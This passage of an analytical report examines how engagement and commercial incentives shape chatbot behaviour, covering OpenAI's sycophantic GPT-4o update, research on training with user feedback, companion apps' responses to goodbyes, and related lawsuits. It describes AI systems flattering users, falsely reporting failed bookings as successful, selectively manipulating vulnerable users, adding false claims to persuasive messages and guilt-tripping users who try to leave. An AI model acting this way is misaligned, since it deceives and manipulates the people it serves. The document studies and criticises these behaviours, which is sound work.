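OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in April 2025, went through each of these stages. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers built many versions of the update and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tried these on some of its users. Four employees said that people preferred the answers from one version, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

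The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought something was wrong with HH, which was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI confirms that some expert testers also thought the model "felt" slightly off. But its release process included no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh its testers' impressions against good scores and happy users. It released the model, which it later said was "the wrong call".

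The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. People soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI says the model also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model.

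OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a more detailed account on 2 May, it said that the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory, and that each had looked beneficial by itself. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This resembles *w* passing 0.4 in the example above, although OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

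Neither explanation says that OpenAI wanted people to use ChatGPT more. The *Times* is the only source for the employees' claim about daily return rates, but the claim is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it compares patterns of use, among other things, in live tests. It is unclear how much the return rate influenced the decision, because users had also rated HH's answers highly.

Users' complaints ended the HH release within days, which suggests that people do limit flattery when it is obvious enough. Complaints were less effective against milder flattery. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from March, and Altman's complaint that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying" covered GG too. OpenAI accepted some flattery in GG to keep a model that was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions, rather than to increase engagement.

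### Growth targets at OpenAI

OpenAI started tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told the *Times* that this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research. By the time of the GPT-4o update, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and more likely to challenge delusions. Some users found it cold and said they had lost a friend. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" over what he called "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". According to four employees, he wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

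OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, replied that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and builds ChatGPT "to help users thrive and reach their goals". She said OpenAI looks at whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful.

The memo is good evidence that OpenAI wanted more frequent use, but weak evidence that it was willing to use flattery to get it, since a company can also attract more daily users by making its product faster or more accurate. Turley's reported remark about the safer chatbot is more troubling because it describes a change that protected some users as a commercial problem. OpenAI also began letting people choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly", which some will use to get more flattery and others to get less.

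### Training a chatbot on simulated users

Researchers can't see inside OpenAI's training process, but they can study how training on user approval changes small models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. The model talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies with the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

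Within a few rounds the model had learned to do harmful things in all four of the settings they tried:

| Setting | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Encourage drug use, theft or violence if the user wanted to hear it |
| Booking travel | Claim that a failed booking had succeeded |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |

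In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour. That is plausible for the bookings, because a real customer can't immediately see that the booking has failed either. It is much less plausible for therapy, where a chatbot that recommended drugs would alarm many people. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy setting with only 2 percent of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and gave everybody else sensible advice.

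A model can score higher by treating vulnerable users differently. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and rate encouragement +1 and honest advice −1, while everyone else does the opposite. Giving everyone honest advice scores an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and encouraging everyone scores −0.96. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the response it prefers scores 1.00. That is only 0.04 more than honest advice for everyone, but training will still favour it if the gain is consistent.

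The simulated users were easy to tell apart because their background descriptions hinted at who was gullible and who was independent. The researchers found that the model could target the gullible users without being told outright who they were. A chatbot with memory might get similar clues from months of conversations. OpenAI says that memory has worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad increase.

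Two safeguards did not work well. When the researchers mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to 75 percent of the total, the harmful behaviour changed little. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. The chatbot then stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage people from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

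Standard sycophancy tests also did not detect the problem. When 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same on these tests as the original model. A company could therefore report a low average sycophancy score for a chatbot that still flatters the people most likely to be harmed.

These results show that training on user approval can produce selective manipulation, but not how often it does in real products. Williams and colleagues used no real people and trained on user approval alone, whereas OpenAI combines it with other signals. The vulnerable group in a real product might also be much smaller than 2 percent. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" to it, which would still be 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

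### How often chatbots take the user's side

The best-known measurements of flattery in real models are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers asked 11 models about personal dilemmas and counted how often the answers endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

The study's headline result, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", appears to be an average of three percentage-point gaps (48, 51 and 47) rather than a relative increase. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's actions 39 percent of the time, so a gap of 48 points puts the models at about 87 percent, more than twice the human rate. According to The Decoder, the gap ranged from 38 points for the least sycophantic model to 55 for the most.

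The 87 percent applies only to answers that took a clear side. Cheng and colleagues explain in a 2025 preprint of the same title that they left out neutral answers and those that endorsed the user only by implication. For a typical model, this left 885 of about 3,000 answers. Chatbots may therefore avoid judging the user more often than they take the user's side.

The second dataset came from a forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models excused the writer in 51 percent of them. According to their preprint, the models had to choose between two verdicts. Random guessing would also have excused about half of the writers, so this result can't distinguish flattery from poor moral judgement. Testing the models on similar posts whose writers were in the right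 would help, because a flattering model would excuse almost all of those writers, rather than the half expected from guessing.

The third dataset is more convincing because it describes harmful or dishonest acts that a good adviser would very rarely endorse, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Of the models' answers that took a clear side, 47 percent endorsed the act.

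Cheng and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 between March and August 2025. Developers have since released several generations of models, so these rates can't be applied to the chatbots of late 2026, which may flatter more or less.

### What flattery does to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had told it to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows the estimated effect of the supportive replies on a seven-point scale.

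| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who got supportive replies rated them as better and trusted their source more. Neither a warm tone nor being told that a person had written the reply made a significant difference to how right they felt. The supportive content seems to have mattered much more than the friendly style, so making a chatbot sound more formal would not fix the problem.

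The effects also appeared in what participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read criticism, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read support.

The evidence about engagement is weaker. Participants said how likely they were to ask again, but Cheng and colleagues did not check whether anyone did. They also compared support only with outright disapproval, and people may have disliked the critical chatbot more than they enjoyed the flattering one. They left out a neutral reply, partly because people often read neutral answers as approval. A further study could test a chatbot that sympathises with the user but still mentions the broken promise. If people returned to it as often as to the flattering one, companies would have much less reason to tolerate flattery.

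The reported results for HH partly fill this gap, because they concern what ChatGPT's users did. People were more likely to return to HH, the version that flattered them. But HH may have differed from the other candidates in several ways, so its flattery may not be why they returned.

### Competing for customers, votes and likes

Training a model on an audience's approval can also make it less truthful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people said which they preferred. The researchers trained the model on the winning version and, in one method, also on the audience's comments. The table shows how the method that included comments changed the share of messages that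 GPT-4o judged to have each problem.

| | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist campaign messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| False claims in campaign messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| False claims in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

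Nine of the ten rates rose, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one case, a news article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote in its post that 80 had died.

El and Zou report that Qwen's false posts rose by 188.6 percent, from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49, which is too large a change to put down to chance. Llama made only about three more misleading pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. Its false posts became less common, so falsehood doesn't always win approval.

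The paper's abstract also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3 percent gain raised misleading pitches by only 5.7 percent. The sales were also simulated, and the gain means the trained model won about 56 percent of its contests against the original. Real people chose the other method's pitches over the original model's at a similar rate, in 520 of 925 comparisons.

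The models in this experiment were writing to win over an audience, while ChatGPT usually answers one person's question, so the results may be more relevant to OpenAI's Sponsored Agents. A business that repeatedly adjusted its agent to sell more could end up with one that exaggerates, even if it instructed the agent to be honest.

### Is funding the cause?

Advertising is not necessary for sycophancy. The GPT-4o update came more than nine months before ChatGPT carried ads. All 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, including Anthropic's ad-free Claude, endorsed users' actions more often than people did. Seven were open-weight models, which people can use without a company trying to bring them back. Training on human preferences seems to be enough to produce sycophancy.

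The ranking of those 11 models can't separate the influence of advertising from other possible causes of sycophancy. The most sycophantic on ordinary advice was one of the Llama models from Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising, while the least sycophantic came from Mistral, which doesn't. But Meta gives the Llama models away, and the two models also differ in size, age and training.

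Funding could still affect how much sycophancy a company tolerates. If a more flattering ChatGPT increased its 1.2 billion weekly users by 1 percent, or 12 million people, those users would bring in $30 million a year from ads at the highest recent rate of about $2.50 per weekly user. If one in twelve also subscribed, at between $8 and $20 a month, they would bring in another $96 million to $240 million a year. The subscription estimate may be too high, since the extra users would probably be less likely to pay than existing ones, but subscriptions could easily give OpenAI a stronger reason to tolerate flattery than advertising does. Companies that make companion apps have an even stronger reason, and some of these apps discourage users from saying goodbye.

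Pressure to increase engagement also comes from a company's investors, not only its advertisers. In a post about its business model, OpenAI points to record numbers of daily and weekly users.

OpenAI's behaviour since April 2025 gives mixed evidence about how much flattery it will tolerate. It released HH despite testers' doubts, and it set a target for daily use after some people had found GPT-5 cold. But it withdrew HH within days, added sycophancy tests to its release process, and promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when live tests looked good. It also made GPT-5 less validating, although it lost some goodwill by doing so.

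OpenAI then said it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, despite protests from the model's fans. The retirement date was four days after OpenAI started testing ads, which counts a little against the idea that advertising made the company more tolerant of flattery. But Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, by its estimate about 100,000 people, so OpenAI probably had little to lose by retiring it. Better evidence would come from how OpenAI treats a popular model that brings people back but fails a sycophancy test.

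OpenAI's internal records could provide direct evidence of how often it rejected a version for being too flattering even though it increased return visits, and whether such rejections became rarer as advertising grew. Outsiders could get weaker evidence by comparing the sycophancy of each new release with that of ad-free rivals.

### The pledge not to optimise for time spent

When OpenAI announced its ads in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The previous August, it had said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. It also began to remind people to take breaks during long sessions. But in the 2025 post, OpenAI also said that it pays attention to whether people return "daily, weekly, or monthly".

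The difference between time spent and return visits matters for flattery. Suppose people use one version of ChatGPT for half an hour twice a week and another for five minutes every day. The second takes up 35 minutes a week instead of 60, but it averages three and a half times as many daily users. OpenAI could choose it without breaking the pledge. That would be good for users if the second version solved their problems faster, but bad for them if they came back every day because it flattered them.

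The pledge is also fairly easy for OpenAI to keep, because long conversations raise its costs but add little revenue from subscriptions or pay-per-click ads. Return visits are probably worth more to OpenAI than long sessions, and it has made no similar promise about them.

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated flattering answers as better and expected to come back for more, so neither ratings nor return visits can reliably separate useful answers from flattering ones. OpenAI's argument that people return to a useful product is partly reasonable, since people do stop using tools that don't work, but they may also return for flattery.

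Heavy use isn't a reliable sign of benefit either. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or unhappy people may have used it more, so the result doesn't show that heavy use caused harm.

Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI keeps the pledge. Communicate Online reported that Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, has publicly warned about the company's commercial incentives.

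### The state lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection law. They allege that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They say OpenAI then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people to plan violence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused ChatGPT of "pretending to be their fake friend". AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of a "reckless pursuit of profit".

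OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, that many other AI products lack. It said that no system can be perfect, that it would keep adding safeguards, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, alleging that they hid serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's announcement. Later that month, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, as Harvey (2026) reported in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The subpoena is part of an investigation, so those states have not necessarily accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

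The states still have to prove their allegations. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway, or whether OpenAI's commercial aims contributed to them.

Public evidence about the GPT-4o update suggests that OpenAI produced the extra flattery by accident, then released it because users liked it, despite its own testers' doubts. The states make a stronger claim, that OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT agreeable to increase use. To show this, they would need stronger evidence, such as internal messages in which managers recognised the flattery and kept it because it brought people back.

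## Do companion apps shape what companions say to keep users and sell upgrades?

Some companion companies have trained or built their chatbots to keep people talking, and popular companions often pressure users who try to leave. It is much less clear that any company designed that pressure. There is even less public evidence on whether companions persuade users to buy upgrades.

### How companions respond to a goodbye

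People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found goodbyes in 23 percent of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 percent of those with Flourish, a wellness companion. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, and more than half of the conversations with the most messages included one. The heaviest users are therefore the most likely to let a company know that they are about to leave.

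The researchers then tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app. Two of the researchers read every reply and agreed closely on which were emotionally manipulative, for example because they made the user feel guilty or hinted at something the user would miss.

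| App | Manipulative replies | Ads at the time | Paid extras at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The study's headline figure of 37 percent is the average for the five apps other than Flourish. It measures how real apps behaved, but with a simulated user.

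"Manipulative" also covers a wide range of replies. The most common category was making users feel they were leaving too soon, but a friend might say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anybody. A few replies counted as manipulative because the companion carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye, which may only mean that the model didn't recognize the goodbye.

Some of the gap between apps may also reflect the characters that users like. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random from those on the screen. Character.AI advertises "millions of user-created Characters", and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will object to a goodbye because that is its role. The companies still bear responsibility, because they decide which characters to show.

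Advertising doesn't explain the pattern well. The three apps with ads averaged 43 percent, compared with 29 percent for the two commercial apps without them, but Chai had ads and the lowest rate of the five. The comparison is a very weak test of whether funding affects the rate, because there are so few apps and they also differ in their models, characters and users.

Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. None of its 200 replies was manipulative, so its true rate of manipulative replies is very probably below 2 percent. Flourish focuses on mental health and is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. It also sold no extras when the researchers tested it. Any of these differences could explain the result, or its developers may have used a model that gives more polite replies.

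### Does the pressure work?

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

In a later experiment, another 1,137 people read a two-line exchange from an imaginary app, ending with either a neutral reply or one of the same five manipulative replies, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines both experiments with the audit of the five commercial apps. The audit percentages are calculated from the published shares, and a few replies fit more than one category.

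| Reply to a goodbye | Share of replies in the audit | Time people stayed | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | n/a | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 13% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Guilt ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 8% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pressure to answer ("You're just going to leave?") | 7% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Teaser ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 6% | 98 seconds | 43 |
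| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 5% | 63 seconds | 74 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's abstract reports an increase in engagement of "up to 14×", which is accurate for messages sent after the teaser but makes the effect sound more dramatic than it was. People sent an average of 0.23 messages after a neutral goodbye and 3.60 after the teaser, and they stayed 82 seconds longer after the teaser.

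The teaser made people more curious, and the other replies made some of them angry enough to write back and object. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain the extra messages. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that about three-quarters of the participants had said again that they wanted to leave. Many had stayed to be polite, including one who offered to come back after eight that evening.

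In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the teaser worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. It made people more curious than a neutral goodbye did, but they did not expect to enjoy continuing any more. The teaser can therefore work without a long relationship, although a 15-minute chat with an unfamiliar chatbot can't show what happens after a year with the same companion.

These experiments share a weakness because the neutral reply closed the conversation, while each of the other replies left something unresolved. A harmless question, such as whether the user still wanted a recipe, might have kept people chatting just as long. The participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may have been happy to continue.

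The figures on leaving the app are less certain than those on time, because people imagined how they would react to an app they had never used. The neutral reply in that experiment was also somewhat curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have made the teaser look better. Still, the difference between the teaser and the guilt-based reply is large. Guilt put people off, while the teaser kept them longest and seemed to do the company no harm.

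Teasers were among the rarest kinds of pressure in the companions' goodbyes, and replies that put people off were just as frequent. This counts somewhat against deliberate design, because if the companies had carefully tuned the goodbyes to keep people, teasers should have been the most common kind. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from developers' instructions, training for engagement, or training for some other purpose.

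### Training a companion on what keeps people talking

Chai has published an unusually frank account of training for engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) say the "critical property to optimise" in a social chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is. The paper is a company document that also reports experiments on the app's real users.

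The chatbot ran on GPT-J, a small open model that Chai had trained further on novels, because training it on ordinary conversations made it bland. Chai then trained a second model to predict which replies would keep people talking. It used 50 million partial conversations from the app, so it did not need to ask people to rate replies. In one version, Chai labeled the last two replies before a user left as failures and all earlier ones as successes. For each new message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted score.

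This way of labelling replies would favour teasers when users say goodbye, without anyone having to ask for them. Suppose someone writes that they are going to bed. Wishing them good night counts as a failure if they then leave, while hinting at a secret counts as a success if they write three more messages. Irvine and colleagues did not report how Chai's goodbyes changed, so this is a prediction based on the method.

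Chai tested three versions of the scoring model on separate groups of new users for 30 days and compared them with a group that had no scoring model. Retention here means the share of users still using the app on day 30.

| The scoring model favoured replies that | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the conversation going | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Users did not ask the chatbot to rewrite | +3.6% | +24.7% |
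| Did both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 new users would have been there on day 30 anyway, the best version would have raised that to about 130. The margins of error are around 4.5 percentage points, so the third version may not be better than the second. The draft also has placeholders for some of its other numbers, which is another reason not to rely on small differences.

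In the second row of the table, training a companion to avoid replies that users wanted rewritten barely lengthened conversations, but it seems to have brought back more people than training for length did. Companies that want to keep users therefore have some reason to improve their companions, and not only to make them harder to leave.

Chai could easily have missed this with its usual testing procedure. Retention takes a month to measure, so the company first compared conversation lengths over about twelve hours, and normally ran the month-long test only on versions that beat the previous best. The version in the second row would probably have failed the twelve-hour comparison. Companies that want quick results will tend to measure conversation time and message counts, so they may select for clinginess even when a better companion would earn them more.

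Two years later, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies to goodbyes among the five commercial apps. This is some evidence against the idea that training for engagement leads directly to guilt-tripping and teasers. Chai may have changed its methods by then, or its training may have affected other parts of the conversation more.

### Follow-up messages

Meta has tested chatbots that message users first. In July 2025 Business Insider reported on guidelines from Alignerr, a company that helps train Meta's customisable chatbots. The guidelines said the project would help "improve re-engagement and user retention", according to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*. For example, a chatbot that had talked to someone about films might later send them a recommendation.

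Reporters saw a contractor's documents on Meta's test of chatbots that message users first, and Meta confirmed the test to TechCrunch, according to heise's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request*. This is much stronger evidence of intent than chatbots' pleas when users say goodbye. A model may produce such pleas because it was trained on a lot of fiction, but it can't message a user the next day unless the company builds a system that lets it.

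Meta also set limits. The Decoder reports that a chatbot could write only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and had to stop after one follow-up if the user didn't reply. Some people will welcome a film recommendation, and one message is mild compared with what many shopping apps send. None of these reports includes data on whether the messages brought people back.

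### Ads and upgrades

Character.AI introduced ads in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Bot Mutiny takes the dates from a court declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams, as quoted by the news site 404 Media. This is the company's own account, reported third-hand, but Adams had little reason to get the dates wrong.

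The audit of goodbyes seems to have taken place shortly before the ads began, so repeating it would give a before-and-after comparison, which is rare in this field. If the share of manipulative replies had risen well above 26.5 percent, advertising would be one possible reason. A change of model could be another, since Adams also wrote that the company had cut costs by adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own.

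Paid features are a more direct way to earn money from attachment. All five commercial apps in the audit sold premium extras. In one teaser that De Freitas and colleagues give as an example, a companion mentions a selfie and asks whether the user wants to see it. The question would prolong the chat even if the picture were free, but if it cost money, the companion would also be making a sales pitch when the user was most curious. The researchers did not count sales pitches, so their study can't show how often this happens.

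When Replika removed erotic roleplay from its app, users reported reactions similar to grief, according to earlier research that De Freitas and colleagues cite. This observational evidence suggests that a company selling intimacy has unusual power over its customers, because it can also change or remove that intimacy. But the removal counts slightly against the idea that Replika would do anything to keep its users happy and paying.

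A fairly simple experiment could test whether companions push upgrades. Researchers could open several hundred new accounts on one app, buy subscriptions for a random half, and send the same messages to the same characters from every account. If the companions on the free accounts steered conversations towards pictures, romance or other paid features, and those on the paid accounts did not, the most likely explanation would be the company's interest in selling upgrades.

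### When the customer is the user

A companion app company gains by keeping its subscribers, even though they pay it directly and it has no advertiser to please in serving them.

Say a subscription costs $10 a month and the computing for it costs $3 (both invented figures). If a share *c* of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 1/*c* months and is worth

$7 ÷ *c*.

With 10 percent cancelling each month, a subscriber is worth $70. If a clingier companion cut cancellations to 8 percent, that would rise to $87.50. If it annoyed users and raised cancellations to 12 percent, it would fall to about $58. A company that tracks cancellations, and not just minutes of use, therefore has a financial reason to encourage attachment but avoid pressure that users resent.

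Long conversations can also lose money. Character.AI's total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, while it spent about $10 million a month on computing in 2025, according to figures that Bot Mutiny quotes. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company considered its business unsustainable even without its legal costs. Another hour of chat with a free user may well have cost the company more than it brought in. But heavy use did offer a way to impress investors, who valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

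This evidence fits the fifth prediction, that the platform's own interest in use and loyalty shapes the answers, much better than the four about advertisers. A companion that asks somebody not to leave isn't promoting a sponsor or hiding a product recall. Advertisers might even object, since they prefer calm surroundings for their ads and few would choose to appear beside a character who has just grabbed the user by the arm. If advertisers' preferences controlled these apps, PolyBuzz and Talkie should have had some of the gentlest goodbyes, but they had the harshest record in the audit.

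Advertising can still add to the pressure, because it rewards time in the app much as it rewards audience flow in television.

### Do people come back because companions help them?

Companies can reply that people return to companions because they feel better for it, and evidence supports this. In earlier experiments, De Freitas and other colleagues found that talking to a companion reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard. Chai's results also suggest that replies that satisfy people improve retention more than replies that merely prolong a conversation.

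But the reply is about why people come back over weeks, while the goodbye experiments are about why they stay after deciding to leave. Someone can value a companion every evening and still lose ten minutes of sleep because of a teaser. In the experiments, people who got the teaser stayed longer without expecting to enjoy it more, so the company can't use the comfort it provided earlier to justify those extra minutes.

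Replies can also satisfy users without helping them. Chai trained its scoring model on which replies users let stand, and a lonely person may let stand a reply that discourages them from seeing friends. Neither use of the rewriting button nor the retention rate would show the harm. Flattery in general assistants raised the same problem, because people preferred the answers that made them less willing to apologise.

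If companies are right that the benefits bring people back, they could stop using guilt and teasers without losing many users. A company could test this by giving a random half of its users companions that always accept a goodbye, then comparing cancellations and loneliness between the two halves after three months. Equal retention would support the companies' argument. If the companions that resist goodbyes kept more subscribers, but their users were no less lonely than the other half, it would be hard to argue that people stayed because the product helped.

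### Lawsuits and the federal inquiry

Several families and states have accused Character.AI of harming its users. Kentucky alleges in its lawsuit that the company designed its characters "to entice children in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing" (Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026)). No court has ruled on this claim.

In October 2026 Kentucky released a fuller version with examples from 2025 of chatbots encouraging self-harm and extreme dieting. Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, notes that it is unclear how these conversations came about. The company has said that it prioritises users' safety. If the examples are accurate, they show a dangerous product, but they are weak evidence that the pursuit of engagement made it dangerous. In some of them the chatbot insulted the user, which seems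 unlikely to keep people using it.

The best-known family case also ended without an answer. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The two sides then settled, and the case formally closed in October 2026, as did three other family suits. By late that month, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to Moen's (2026) review of court records in *ai chatbot lawsuits*.

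Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October and put itself up for sale. On 2 December it announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the bidder had also sought users' accounts and chat logs, and that 42 state attorneys general had moved to block the sale over children's privacy. Smythe argued that media companies sell their audience's attention, and a failed companion company may also be able to sell what users told its chatbots in confidence.

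The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has asked companies about their motives more directly than the plaintiffs in any of the lawsuits. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI's owner, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. The orders are part of a study with no specific law enforcement purpose. Of the five apps that pressured departing users in the audit, the study covers only Character.AI.

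The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* asked for details going back to January 2022. On money and engagement, the companies had to provide:

- every way they earn or plan to earn money from companions, and any link they had drawn between income and measured use;
- monthly revenue from each source, broken down by users' age group;
- their plans to make chats longer or more frequent, including what they had told investors;
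- features that were designed to lengthen chats, or that did so or were likely to;
- what they tell users about outputs that a third party has paid for.

The fourth item is well chosen because it covers unintended pressure. A company that hadn't designed its companions' pleas would still have to report them if it knew they kept people talking. The last item is a weaker check on advertisers' influence because it would reveal only what companies disclose about paid outputs.

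In the order, the FTC also asked how many minutes a day people spend with companions, at the median and at the 75th and 95th percentiles. An average would hide the heaviest users, who are the most likely to say goodbye and so to see how the companion responds. But the FTC promised to report confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so even a thorough public report might not identify the companies that earn most from those users.

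## What could keep commercial pressure out of the answers?

A company could keep some commercial pressure out of its chatbot's answers by refusing ads, disclosing payments or letting outsiders inspect the system, but none of these would remove all of it. The company's wish to keep its users is the hardest pressure to remove, because it would remain even if all ads were banned.

### Refusing to carry ads

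Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* explains that people tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine, and that an "appreciable portion" of conversations with Claude are sensitive or deeply personal. Developers are also still learning how the goals they set for a model affect its behaviour, so a goal of earning advertising revenue could have unpredictable effects. In Anthropic's example of a person who can't sleep, a chatbot without ads would consider stress, surroundings and habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell.

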